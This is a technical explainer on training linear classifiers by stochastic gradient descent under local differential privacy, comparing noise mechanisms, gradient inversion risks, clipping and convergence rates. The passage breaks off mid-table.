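# Training linear classifiers with stochastic gradient descent under local differential privacy: the cost in accuracy and the effect of mini-batches

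## Linear classifiers, stochastic gradient descent and local differential privacy

Local differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for data collection in which each person randomizes their own data before anyone else sees it. The organization that gathers the reports never holds a true record, but it can still estimate averages over many people because the random errors largely cancel. Training a simple machine-learning model mostly requires averages, so the organization can fit a classifier, such as one that predicts a diagnosis from a few measurements, without seeing the original data. The randomness reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the strength of the guarantee, the number of people who take part and the way the training procedure combines their reports.

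Local differential privacy grew out of survey research. In 1965, S. L. Warner proposed that people use a chance device to randomize their answers to embarrassing questions, so that no single answer reveals the truth about the person who gave it. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) turned this idea into a general model of learning. *Privacy Aware Learning* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013), first circulated in 2012, showed that stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, learns from randomized reports at the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

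### The classifier and its losses

A linear classifier assigns a person one of two labels, +1 or −1, based on d numbers that describe them, the features x. It multiplies each feature by that feature's weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x, and the label is the sign of the score. The boundary between the labels is a straight line when there are two features and its flat equivalent, a hyperplane, when there are more. An intercept, which lets the boundary miss the origin, is one more weight, attached to a feature that equals 1 for everyone.

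Training means choosing w from examples whose labels y are already known. The obvious goal, the fewest mistakes, is awkward to pursue directly: the number of mistakes jumps as w changes and has no useful slope in between. Practitioners therefore minimize a smoother penalty, the loss, which depends on the product y(w·x). This product, the margin, is positive when the classifier is right. Two losses are common:

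- logistic loss: ℓ(w, x, y) = log(1 + e^(−y w·x))
- hinge loss: ℓ(w, x, y) = max(0, 1 − y w·x)

At a margin of −2, a confident mistake, the logistic loss is 2.13 and the hinge loss is 3. At a margin of +2, the losses are 0.13 and 0.

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2014), in *Learning from Data with Heterogeneous Noise using SGD*, write the full training problem in its usual form. For n people, it is to find the w that minimizes

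f(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The first term, the regularization, keeps the weights small, so that a few odd examples cannot pull them far, and it curves the objective enough to give it a single lowest point. The number λ sets its strength.

The gradient of this objective is the vector of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. One person's example contributes λw + ∇ℓ(w, x, y). For the logistic loss,

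∇ℓ(w, x, y) = −yx / (1 + e^(y w·x))

and for the hinge loss ∇ℓ is −yx when the margin is below 1 and zero when it is above. In both cases the gradient of the loss is the person's own feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. If everyone scales their features so that ‖x‖ is at most 1, no such gradient is longer than 1, and the privacy mechanisms for gradients rely on that limit. The same formula is also the source of the privacy problem.

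### One step of training, alone and in a batch

Computing the full gradient takes everybody's data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent uses one example at a time:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ(λwₜ + ∇ℓ(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ))

Here ηₜ is the step size. Song and colleagues use a common schedule in which ηₜ decreases in proportion to 1/t. If a step takes w outside a ball of radius 1/λ, they move it back into the ball.

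Suppose training starts with w = (0.5, −0.5), λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.5. The first person, Ana, has features (0.6, 0.8) and label +1. Her score is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the classifier mislabels her. The logistic gradient is −(0.6, 0.8)/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or (−0.315, −0.420). Adding λw = (0.05, −0.05) gives (−0.265, −0.470), and subtracting half of that from w gives new weights of (0.633, −0.265). Ana's score is now about +0.17, so the classifier labels her correctly.

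A mini-batch step averages the loss gradients of b people before it changes the weights:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ(λwₜ + (1/b) Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ))

with the sum running over the batch. Suppose Ben, with features (0.8, −0.6) and label −1, joins Ana in a batch of two. At the starting weights his score is +0.7, also wrong, and his gradient is (0.535, −0.401). In the first coordinate the two gradients pull in opposite directions and mostly cancel; in the second they agree. Their average is (0.110, −0.410), and the step leads to w = (0.420, −0.270). Ana's score rises to 0.04, barely correct. Ben's falls to 0.50, still wrong but less so.

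If the two examples had come one after the other at the same step size, the weights would have ended at (0.337, −0.054), about twice as far from the start. Batching changes how far the weights move as well as their direction, because in one pass, with each person's data entering only one update, n people supply n/b updates instead of n. Comparing batch sizes at a fixed step size therefore mixes two changes, which matters once the gradients carry privacy noise, because averaging also reduces that noise.

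### What a gradient gives away

In federated learning, a server sends the current weights to people's devices and each device sends back a gradient, so the raw records stay on the devices. For a linear classifier, this protects very little by itself. Mandal and Gong (2020) explain why in *PrivFL*. When the model has an intercept, one person's gradient contains an error term e for the intercept and e times the corresponding feature for each other weight. Dividing the other entries by e recovers all the features exactly.

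With an intercept weight of 0, Ana's device would send (−0.525, −0.315, −0.420). Dividing the second and third entries by the first recovers her features, 0.6 and 0.8. The sign of the first entry also reveals her label, because it is negative for people labelled +1 and positive for people labelled −1. Including the regularization term would not protect her, because the server has λ and w and can subtract that term.

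The division also works for neural networks. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that it recovers the input to any fully connected layer (a layer in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs), wherever the layer sits, provided that the relevant derivatives are not all zero. Bouros and Liavas (2026) show in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that, for a batch, the same ratio is a mix of the batch's inputs with weights that add up to 1. A linear classifier has a single output, so it yields one such mix per step and the individual records stay mixed together. A layer with many units yields many mixes, which a dishonest server can exploit. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the server choose the network's weights to isolate single people, and recovered records from data tables exactly,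 even from large batches.

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to real systems. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that many reconstructions depend on simplified architectures or idealized training conditions. This objection is fair for large networks but matters less for linear classifiers, because one person's features can be recovered from an unprotected gradient without optimization or a special architecture, as long as the error term is not zero. Averaging over a batch hides individuals only from a party that never receives their separate gradients, so someone else has to average them first.

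### The guarantee

Local differential privacy has each device randomize its report. Let M be the randomizer, and let a record consist of a person's features and label. M satisfies the guarantee with privacy parameter ε if, for every two possible records u and u′ and every set S of possible reports,

P(M(u) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(u′) ∈ S)

The bound also holds with u and u′ swapped, so no record makes any report more than e^ε times as likely as any other record does. At ε = 0 the reports carry no information about the records, and the constraint weakens as ε grows. The condition applies to every pair of records, however different, and does not depend on what the recipient already knows or how much computing power the recipient has.

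Warner's survey method, randomized response, is the simplest example. In the version that Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe, respondents give the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3. A "yes" is then twice as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.69. In general, randomized response with parameter ε gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise.

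*Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) explains how a given ε protects the person who answers. Suppose somebody sees one report and must decide whether the record behind it was u or u′, when both were equally likely beforehand. Whatever rule they use, they will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε).

To prove this, let a be the chance of deciding u′ when the truth is u, and c the chance of deciding u when the truth is u′. The reports that lead to the decision u′ have probability a under u and 1 − c under u′, so the guarantee requires 1 − c ≤ e^ε a. Likewise, the remaining reports give 1 − a ≤ e^ε c. Adding the two inequalities gives 2 − (a + c) ≤ e^ε(a + c), so the overall error rate, (a + c)/2, is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). Randomized response meets this bound exactly, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

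| ε | e^ε | Chance of a true answer in randomized response | Lowest possible error when guessing between two records | Highest level to which a 1% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 35.5% |

The last column drops the assumption of even odds. By Bayes' rule, a report can multiply the odds between two possibilities by at most e^ε, so an observer who gave a 1% chance to a true "yes" can end up at 2.7% when ε = 1, but at more than a third when ε = 4. Duchi and colleagues concentrate on values of ε up to 1, which they regard as reasonable levels of disclosure risk. At ε = 4 the guarantee still holds formally, but it leaves a person little deniability. Now that large technology companies and the Census Bureau use differential privacy, NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines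 for judging such guarantees. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible, which no positive ε can guarantee.

The survey also gives a simple example of how privacy reduces accuracy. Suppose the true share of "yes" in a large population is 20% and 1,000 people respond. With ε = 1, about 36% of the reports will be "yes". The analyst knows the chance of a false answer, so they can correct for it by subtracting 0.269 from the observed share and dividing by 0.462. The estimate is right on average, but the division magnifies the random error in the observed share. The standard error is 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points with honest answers. At ε = 0.25 it is nearly 13 points, which is too large to tell 20% from 10%.

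### When a trusted party holds the data

Central differential privacy, the better-known form, applies the same inequality at a different point. People hand over their true records to a trusted party, which runs a randomized algorithm A on the whole collection and publishes only the result. For any two collections D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S)

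Local privacy is the special case in which each collection contains one person, and it requires much more noise. One person can shift the average of n yes-or-no answers by at most 1/n, so the trusted party can hide anyone's contribution with a single random error of average size 1/(nε). In the survey above, at ε = 1, that is a tenth of a percentage point. Under local privacy, each respondent must randomize their own answer, and for small ε the error of the average is around 1/(ε√n). The gap is far wider for some tasks. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found that local algorithms need exponentially more data than central ones to learn a parity function (whether an unknown subset of a record's bits contains an odd number of ones).

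In return, people do not have to trust the collector. A breach, a subpoena or a dishonest employee can expose only what the devices sent. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) treats the choice of privacy model as a matter of trust and control over raw data, and lists a distributed model beside the central and local ones.

To train a classifier under local privacy, each person's device computes the gradient at the current weights and sends the server a randomized version of it. The weights depend on earlier reports, so each new report depends on those as well as on the owner's record. Duchi and colleagues define local privacy for such sequential protocols by requiring the same inequality to hold whatever the earlier reports were. The server can then average the reports, use them to update the weights and publish the final classifier without weakening anyone's privacy guarantee.

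Asking the same person twice weakens the privacy guarantee. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues count the privacy parameters of all reports on one record against a single total, so a person with a privacy budget of ε = 1 who answers ten times has an average of 0.1 for each answer. Ordinary training passes over the data many times, but under local privacy the natural choice is a single pass, in which each person uses the whole of ε on one noisy gradient.

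## How a person's gradient is made private

Each device makes sure that its owner's gradient has length at most 1, then randomizes the gradient and sends the noisy result to the server. The server adds the regularization term λw, which depends only on the weights, and then updates w. If people instead perturbed their features and label once and sent those, the gradients computed from them would generally be wrong even on average.

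The mean of a noisy gradient over the device's random choices must equal the true gradient. This matters more than the accuracy of any single report. A device that always sent a vector of zeros would give perfect privacy with a squared error of at most 1, which at ε = 1 is far lower than the error of any mechanism below. But the server could not work out which way to move the weights, however many reports it received.

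### How far apart two gradients can be

The privacy guarantee covers every pair of records, so the randomness has to hide the largest possible difference between two people's gradients. Two vectors of length at most 1 can be at most 2 apart, which happens when both have length 1 and point in opposite directions. Privacy researchers call this largest distance the sensitivity.

Under the hinge loss, two records' gradients can easily be the full distance of 2 apart. At the starting weights of the earlier example, (0.5, −0.5), Ana's features (0.6, 0.8) and label +1 give a hinge gradient of (−0.6, −0.8). With the label −1, the same features would give (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly 2 away. Under the logistic loss, the gradients of these two records are only 1 apart, but some pairs of records have gradients nearly 2 apart when the weights are large. The device therefore uses 2 as the maximum distance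 under either loss.

### Three kinds of added noise

**Radial noise.** Song and colleagues add a random vector z with density proportional to exp(−(ε/2)‖z‖), which depends only on the length of z. If the true gradient is g, the density of a report r is proportional to exp(−(ε/2)‖r − g‖). For another gradient g′, the ratio of the two densities is

exp((ε/2)(‖r − g′‖ − ‖r − g‖))

By the triangle inequality, the two lengths differ by at most ‖g − g′‖, which is at most 2, so the ratio never exceeds e^ε. The sensitivity is 2, which is why ε is divided by 2.

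To draw this noise, the device picks a direction uniformly at random and a length from a gamma distribution with mean 2d/ε and variance 4d/ε². The expected squared length is the square of the mean plus the variance:

V = 4d²/ε² + 4d/ε² = 4(d² + d)/ε²

With d = 15 weights and ε = 1, V is 960. The average length of the noise is 30, while the gradient's length is at most 1. The noise density is highest at zero, but in 15 dimensions the volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r¹⁴, so most of the probability lies far from zero.

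**Laplace noise.** The older recipe adds independent noise to each coordinate, with density proportional to exp(−|z|/s) and variance 2s². What counts here is the sum of the absolute differences between two gradients, coordinate by coordinate. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD*, bound this sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: it is at most √d times the ordinary distance, or 2√d. The scale s must then be 2√d/ε, each coordinate has variance 8d/ε², and

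V = 8d²/ε²

which is 1,800 in the worked case. A cruder approach would be to treat the coordinates as 15 separate answers, each between −1 and 1 and each with a privacy parameter of ε/15. That costs 8d³/ε², or 27,000.

**Gaussian noise.** Normally distributed noise cannot satisfy the guarantee as the report has stated it so far. The ratio between two normal densities with different centres grows without limit in the tails, so some rare reports will always exceed any e^ε. Gaussian noise needs a relaxed condition with a second parameter, δ:

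P(M(u) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(u′) ∈ S) + δ

Roughly, the original bound holds except with probability δ. This probability has to be very small, because a device that sent the true gradient with probability δ and pure noise otherwise would satisfy the condition even at ε = 0. With δ = 0.00001 and a million people, about ten would have their true gradients exposed.

The classical formula gives each coordinate a standard deviation of σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity. With Δ = 2 this makes

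V = 8d · ln(1.25/δ)/ε²

or about 1,410 in the worked case. V grows with d and not with d², because the noise along the line between two gradients is all that protects them, and the amount needed there does not depend on how many other directions exist.

*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) states the formula for ε below 1 and shows that it cannot hold for all larger values. As ε grows, the standard deviation has to stay above Δ/√(2ε), but the formula shrinks it in proportion to 1/ε. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that at δ = 0.00001 the formula does not give the promised privacy once ε exceeds 8.43, and lists twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used the formula where it does not hold.

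For small ε the formula adds more noise than necessary. It rests on a sufficient condition, that the logarithm of the density ratio exceeds ε with probability at most δ, and then on an approximation to the normal tail. Balle and Wang replaced both with an exact criterion. Gaussian noise satisfies the relaxed guarantee if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A computer can solve this for the smallest σ. In the worked case σ falls from 9.7 to 7.5 and V from about 1,410 to about 835, which is slightly less than radial noise but comes with the weaker guarantee.

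### Sampling from half a sphere

Duchi and colleagues do not add noise to the gradient at all. Their device sends a random point on a large sphere, and the gradient only influences which half of the sphere the point comes from. For a gradient g of length at most 1, the device does the following:

1. It rounds g to length 1 at random. It takes the unit vector in the direction of g with probability 1/2 + ‖g‖/2, and the opposite unit vector otherwise. The average of the two is g.
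2. It splits a sphere of radius B into the half that lies on the side of the rounded vector and the half that lies opposite.
3. It chooses the near half with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the far half otherwise.
4. It sends a uniformly random point from the chosen half.

The third step is Warner's randomized response, applied to one bit. Every point on the sphere has one of two densities, and their ratio is e^ε, so the guarantee holds for every pair of gradients. The radius corrects for everything that the randomization shrinks:

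B = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √π · Γ((d + 1)/2)/Γ(d/2)

The first factor corrects for the random choice of half, just as dividing by 0.462 did in the survey example. The factors with the gamma function Γ correct for the fact that a random point in a half-sphere lies, on average, only partly in the direction of the half-sphere's centre.

Ana's logistic gradient was (−0.315, −0.420), with length 0.525. Her device keeps its direction with probability 76% and reverses it with probability 24%. At ε = 1, with two weights, the device then sends a random point on a circle of radius 3.40. This point lies in the half of the circle centred on her gradient's original direction with probability 62%. An observer who sees the point learns little about her, but the average of many such points would be close to (−0.315, −0.420).

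With 15 weights and ε = 1, B is 10.3 and B² is about 107. Because the report always has length B, the noise variance V is B² minus the squared length of the true gradient, so it lies between 106 and 107. For small ε, B² is close to 2πd/ε². The table shows how much the dependence on d matters at ε = 1. Its figures for Gaussian noise use the classical formula with δ = 0.00001.

| Mechanism | Expected squared length | d = 2 | d = 15 | d = 100 |
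|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial noise | 4(d² + d)/ε² | 24 | 960 | 40,400 |
| Laplace noise on each coordinate | 8d²/ε² | 32 | 1,800 | 80,000 |
| Gaussian noise | 8d · ln(1.25/δ)/ε² | 188 | 1,410 | 9,390 |
| Half-sphere sampling | B², about 2πd/ε² for small ε | 12 | 107 | 732 |

Part of the advantage of half-sphere sampling is that its reports cannot be extreme. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) explain this for a single number between −1 and 1 in *Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy*. There, half-sphere sampling at ε = 1 reduces to sending either +2.16 or −2.16, with a variance of at most 4.7. Laplace noise has a variance of 8 because it occasionally produces very large values. But this accounts for only a factor of about two, and the gap between half-sphere sampling and radial noise at d = 15 is a factor of nine.

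The rest comes from how much of the privacy allowance each mechanism uses. The guarantee allows the logarithm of the density ratio to reach ε for every report. Consider two opposite gradients of length 1. Under half-sphere sampling, the logarithm is exactly ε or −ε for every point the device can send. Under radial noise, it comes close to ε only if the noise happens to point along the line between the two gradients. In 15 dimensions a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to any given line, so the typical size of the logarithm is only about 0.26ε. The noise has to be large enough for the rarest reports, which makes it much larger than the others need. This waste grows with the number of dimensions, which explains why V grows as d² for radial noise and as d for half-sphere sampling. Laplace noise has the same flaw, and Duchi and colleagues proved that no estimator built on Laplace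 reports can avoid the d². Gaussian noise avoids it by exempting the rarest reports from the limit of ε, but this introduces δ and a logarithm that depends on δ.

The length of the report also depends on the shape of the bound. Duchi and colleagues give a companion mechanism for records in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. It returns a random corner of a larger cube. The device could use this mechanism, since a gradient of length 1 satisfies the condition, but each coordinate of the report would then be +10.3 or −10.3. The squared length would be about 1,600, fifteen times that of half-sphere sampling, because the mechanism is designed to protect vectors as long as √d, a length that gradients never reach.

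Half-sphere sampling loses its advantage over radial noise when privacy is weak. Even with an unlimited ε, the device sends a random point from a half-sphere, so at d = 15 the squared length never falls below 23. Radial noise keeps shrinking as ε grows and becomes the better choice at about ε = 6.5. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness for single numbers and designed a "piecewise" mechanism, which keeps reports within fixed limits and makes values near the true one more likely. At ε = 4 its worst-case variance is 0.24, against 0.5 for Laplace noise and 1.08 for the two-valued report. They extended it to many coordinates and used it to train logistic regression and support vector machines (linear classifiers with the hinge loss) by stochastic gradient descent.

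The server can also correct the reports after it receives them, and Balle and Wang examine one such correction for Gaussian noise. If the true entries are normally distributed around zero with variance s², the best estimate of each one is the noisy entry multiplied by s²/(s² + σ²). With 15 weights, a gradient of length about 1 and σ = 7.5, that factor is about 0.001. Multiplying every gradient by a constant is the same as reducing the step size, so training with suitably small steps already makes this correction.

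### Keeping gradients bounded

These variances assume that no gradient is longer than 1. If the limit is C instead, the device must multiply its noise by C, and V grows by a factor of C². For the logistic and hinge losses, scaling the features is enough to enforce the limit, but the system's designers must choose the scale without looking at the data, because the largest value in a data set reveals something about the person it belongs to. Scaling to fit a few extreme records also reduces accuracy, because typical gradients shrink while the noise stays the same. If the longest feature vector is ten times as long as a typical one, typical gradients shrink to a tenth of their size.

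The usual way to limit a gradient's length is clipping, in which the device shortens any gradient longer than C to length C and keeps its direction. Mallows weights, an alternative from robust statistics, multiply each person's gradient by a factor that depends only on their features and is small when those features are extreme. Both methods enforce the limit, but they affect the solution differently.

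Suppose some people share a feature vector x of length 3, 90% of them have the label +1, and the classifier has already reached the correct weights. The logistic gradient is then −0.1x for those labelled +1 and 0.9x for those labelled −1. The average gradient is 0.9 × (−0.1x) + 0.1 × 0.9x = 0, so on average the weights do not change. The two gradients have lengths 0.3 and 2.7. Clipping at 1 leaves the shorter one unchanged and shortens the longer one to 1. The average then has length 0.17 and points opposite to x, so a descent step moves the weights in the direction of x, and training settles on weights that are too large. Multiplying the original gradients by a Mallows weight of 1/3 instead shortens them to 0.1 and 0.9, so neither is clipped and their average is still zero.

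Shi and colleagues observed this bias when they ran private logistic regression 100 times on simulated data whose four true weights all equalled 1. With clipping, the estimates were too high, whether they used the final weights or the averaged iterate (the mean of all the weights visited during training). The bias did not arise with Mallows weights, so they prefer that method. Their argument for it assumes that the logistic model is correct. If the model is wrong, giving some people less weight also changes which classifier is best.

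Clipping may harm classification less than the simulation suggests. The predicted label depends only on the sign of the score, so if clipping inflated all the weights by the same factor, the predicted probabilities would be too close to 0 or 1, but the labels would not change.

### The best possible report

Half-sphere sampling has the best possible dependence on d and, for small ε, on ε, but it can still be improved by a constant factor. In *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, Asi, Feldman and Talwar (2022) found that the exact optimum belongs to PrivUnit, a family of mechanisms that Bhowmick and colleagues introduced in 2018. PrivUnit replaces the half-sphere with a cap, the set of points whose direction is within a certain angle of the gradient's. The device sends a random point from the cap with probability p and a random point from the rest of the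 sphere otherwise. Both the size of the cap and p depend on ε.

Their proof narrows down the form of an optimal mechanism. They first show that the server loses nothing by averaging the reports, provided that each report is right on average. They then show that the mechanism can treat all directions alike, since rotating the input at random and rotating the output back does not increase the worst-case error, and that all reports can have the same length. The requirement that reports be right on average then fixes that length, and reports that point more closely towards the true gradient can be shorter. The privacy guarantee allows the density on the sphere to vary by a factor of at most e^ε. Within this limit, the best mechanism gives the high density to the points closest to the gradient, which form a cap, and the low density to all others.

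At d = 15 and ε = 1, PrivUnit's best cap covers 35% of the sphere, the device picks it with probability 59%, and the squared length of the report is about 92. Half-sphere sampling gives 107, which is only 16% worse. The difference is much larger at ε = 4, where privacy is weaker. The best cap then covers 7% of the sphere, and the squared length drops to 6.8, compared with 24.5 for half-sphere sampling and 60 for radial noise. A system with ε = 4 should therefore use PrivUnit, but it offers little benefit at the small values of ε that Duchi and colleagues recommend.

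The theorem covers every mechanism that satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0 and is right on average, so no later mechanism of this kind can have a lower worst-case variance. Allowing a small δ would not help much. Asi and colleagues point out that any local mechanism with a positive δ can be converted into one with δ = 0 by changing the distribution of its reports by an amount of order δ. Later research has therefore improved things other than variance, such as ease of computation. Asi and colleagues proposed PrivUnitG, which replaces the uniform distribution on the sphere with a Gaussian one. Its error approaches that of PrivUnit as d grows, and its best settings are easier to compute because they do not depend on d. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (2023) builds on PrivUnitG and uses random projections to produce reports faster.

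In 2025, *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* showed that the mechanism of Duchi and colleagues, with a suitably weighted average, is also optimal when people choose different values of ε. Optimal here means that the error exceeded only with small probability is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, so the result does not conflict with PrivUnit's smaller variance.

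Other recent work seeks exact optima for simpler data. For single numbers, *Certifiably Optimal Mechanisms for Numerical Data under Local Differential Privacy* (Baek, Kim and Chung, 2025) uses convex optimization on a grid of values to compute a mechanism and a lower bound on the worst-case variance of any unbiased mechanism. A designer can use the bound to see how far a given mechanism is from the optimum. *Optimal Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in LDP* (Nam, Park and Lee, 2026) covers a wide range of statistical tasks on data that take finitely many values. When the task treats all k possible values alike, it reduces the search for the best mechanism to a comparison of k − 1 candidates. Neither method applies directly to gradients, which are vectors with continuous entries, and PrivUnit remains the benchmark for those.

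## How the noise slows convergence

The simplest way to train on noisy gradients is to let each person contribute to exactly one update. The server starts with all weights at zero and goes through the n people in an order that does not depend on their data. For t = 1, 2, …, n:

1. The server sends the current weights wₜ to person t.
2. Person t's device computes the gradient ∇ℓ(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ), which has length at most 1.
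3. The device randomizes this gradient with privacy parameter ε and sends the result, rₜ.
4. The server sets wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ(λwₜ + rₜ). If the new weights lie outside the ball of radius 1/λ, it moves them back to the nearest point of the ball.
5. The server updates the averaged iterate, w̄ₜ = w̄ₜ₋₁ + (wₜ − w̄ₜ₋₁)/t.

*Privacy Aware Learning*, by Duchi and colleagues, describes the exchange in steps 1 to 3. The server stores only two vectors, the current weights and the averaged iterate, and can discard each report after using it. The exchange is slow because person t cannot answer until the server has processed the report of person t − 1. At one second per exchange, 60,000 people would take almost 17 hours.

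### Why one report each keeps the guarantee at ε

Ana's report changes the weights, and the weights influence the reports of everyone who comes after her. It may therefore seem that her privacy weakens as training goes on. To see that it does not, fix any complete sequence of reports r₁, …, rₙ. Its probability density is the product

q(r₁ | u₁, w₁) · q(r₂ | u₂, w₂) · … · q(rₙ | uₙ, wₙ)

where uₜ is person t's record and q is the density of the randomizer. Now replace Ana's record with any other. The server computes the weights from the reports alone, and the reports are fixed, so none of the weights change. The only factor that changes is the one for Ana's own report, and it changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Later reports do depend on Ana's data, but only through the noisy report that she has already sent.

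If people use different privacy parameters, Shi and colleagues give the largest one as the guarantee for the whole sequence. The argument above implies a slightly stronger guarantee, because each person's factor changes by no more than their own parameter allows.

### What repeated participation would cost

A system that asks each person m times can use only ε/m for each report if the total is to stay within ε. Radial noise has a variance proportional to 1/ε², so the variance of each report rises by a factor of m², while the server receives only m times as many reports. The variance of their overall mean therefore goes from V/n to m²V/(mn), which is m times as large.

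With 60,000 people, 15 weights, ε = 1 and one report each, V is 960 and the mean of all the noise vectors has an expected squared length of 0.016. With ten reports each, V rises to 96,000 and the expected squared length to 0.16. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting updates. To keep the noise in each update at a given level, the server needs groups m² times as large. It has only m times as many reports, so the number of updates falls by a factor of m.

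The factor of m² is exact for radial and Laplace noise, and approximate for half-sphere sampling and PrivUnit when ε is small. At larger ε the penalty is smaller but remains. For example, one PrivUnit report at ε = 4 has a squared length of 6.8. Four reports at ε = 1 each have a squared length of 92, and their mean still has more than three times the variance of the single report.

Gaussian noise behaves differently if the system accepts the relaxed guarantee with δ and adds up the privacy loss exactly. Someone trying to tell two records apart from m reports can measure each report along the line between the two possible gradients and add the results. The gap between the two cases grows to mΔ, but the standard deviation of the summed noise grows only to √m·σ, so the m reports together are as revealing as one report with standard deviation σ/√m. To keep the same privacy guarantee, σ must rise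 by a factor of √m, which multiplies the variance of each report by m. Averaging the m reports divides the variance by m, which exactly offsets the increase.

This accounting is easiest in Gaussian differential privacy, a variant that Shi and colleagues use. Its parameter μ equals Δ/σ, and telling two records apart is at least as hard as using one draw to tell a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The parameters of m reports combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so each report can use μ/√m. Repeated participation then has no noise penalty, and it may help a little because people give some of their gradients at better weights. Simply dividing both ε and δ by m brings back the factor of m². Under the strict guarantee with δ = 0, one pass remains the right choice when ε is small.

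### The error recursion

The noise has mean zero, so it does not push the weights in any particular direction. It slows training because it makes every step longer than it should be. Let w* be the weights that minimize the expected objective over the population,

f(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + E ℓ(w, x, y)

and let Dₜ be the expected squared distance between wₜ and w*. Expanding the square in the update rule gives

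‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2ηₜ(λwₜ + rₜ)·(wₜ − w*) + ηₜ²‖λwₜ + rₜ‖²

This is an inequality because the ball contains w*, so moving the weights back into it can only bring them closer.

Now average over the choice of person and the device's randomness. In the middle term, the report's mean is the true gradient, so the privacy noise disappears and ∇f(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*) remains. The regularization makes f strongly convex, which means that f curves upwards by at least λ in every direction. This product is therefore at least λ‖wₜ − w*‖². In the last term the noise is squared and does not disappear. The vectors λwₜ and ∇ℓ each have length at most 1, so their sum has a squared length of at most 4, and the noise adds V. Together,

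Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 2ληₜ)Dₜ + ηₜ²(4 + V)

Each step removes a share 2ληₜ of the existing error and adds ηₜ²(4 + V). *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2011) uses a similar recursion for training without privacy, where a constant G² bounds the squared length of a stochastic gradient. Privacy raises that constant from 4 to 4 + V.

With a constant step size η, the bound stops falling when the two effects balance, at

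D = η(4 + V)/(2λ)

More people do not lower this floor. A smaller step size does, but it also slows the approach, so the step size has to shrink during training. The choice ηₜ = 1/(λt) leads to

Dₜ ≤ (4 + V)/(λ²t) for t ≥ 3

The proof is short. At t = 2 the factor 1 − 2ληₜ is zero, so the starting point drops out and D₃ is at most (4 + V)/(4λ²). If the bound holds at some later t, the recursion gives

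Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (4 + V)/λ² · (1/t − 1/t²)

and 1/t − 1/t² is less than 1/(t + 1).

Privacy therefore leaves the 1/t rate unchanged and multiplies the bound by 1 + V/4. With λ = 0.1, 60,000 people, d = 15 and ε = 1, the bound on the squared distance is 0.007 without noise, 0.18 with half-sphere sampling and 1.6 with radial noise. The server would need about 28 times as many people to bring the half-sphere bound down to 0.007.

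These bounds are on the average error over many training runs, but a server trains only once. For smooth, strongly convex objectives, *Revisiting Stochastic Gradient Descent for Strongly Convex Objectives* (2025) proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, the last iterate's error after k steps is of order log(1/β)/k. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% only triples this bound. The result applies to the regularized logistic loss but not to the hinge loss, which is not smooth.

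### Step sizes and the averaged iterate

The schedule 1/(λt) requires knowing λ, which measures how strongly the objective curves. Shi and colleagues analyse step sizes of the form η/t^a, where a controls how fast the steps shrink. For strongly convex objectives, a below 1 and gradients of length at most 1, their bound on the last iterate's squared distance to the optimum has the leading term (1 + V)η/(λn^a). Up to a constant factor, this is the floor for a constant step size, with η replaced by the final step size, η/n^a. As the steps shrink, the floor falls and the weights stay in approximate balance.

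The table lists the rates they prove, without constants or logarithmic factors. The excess loss is the expected loss minus its minimum, and its rates do not require strong convexity.

| Exponent a | Squared distance, last iterate | Squared distance, averaged iterate | Excess loss, last iterate | Excess loss, averaged iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) | no useful rate | n^(−1/3) |
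| 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
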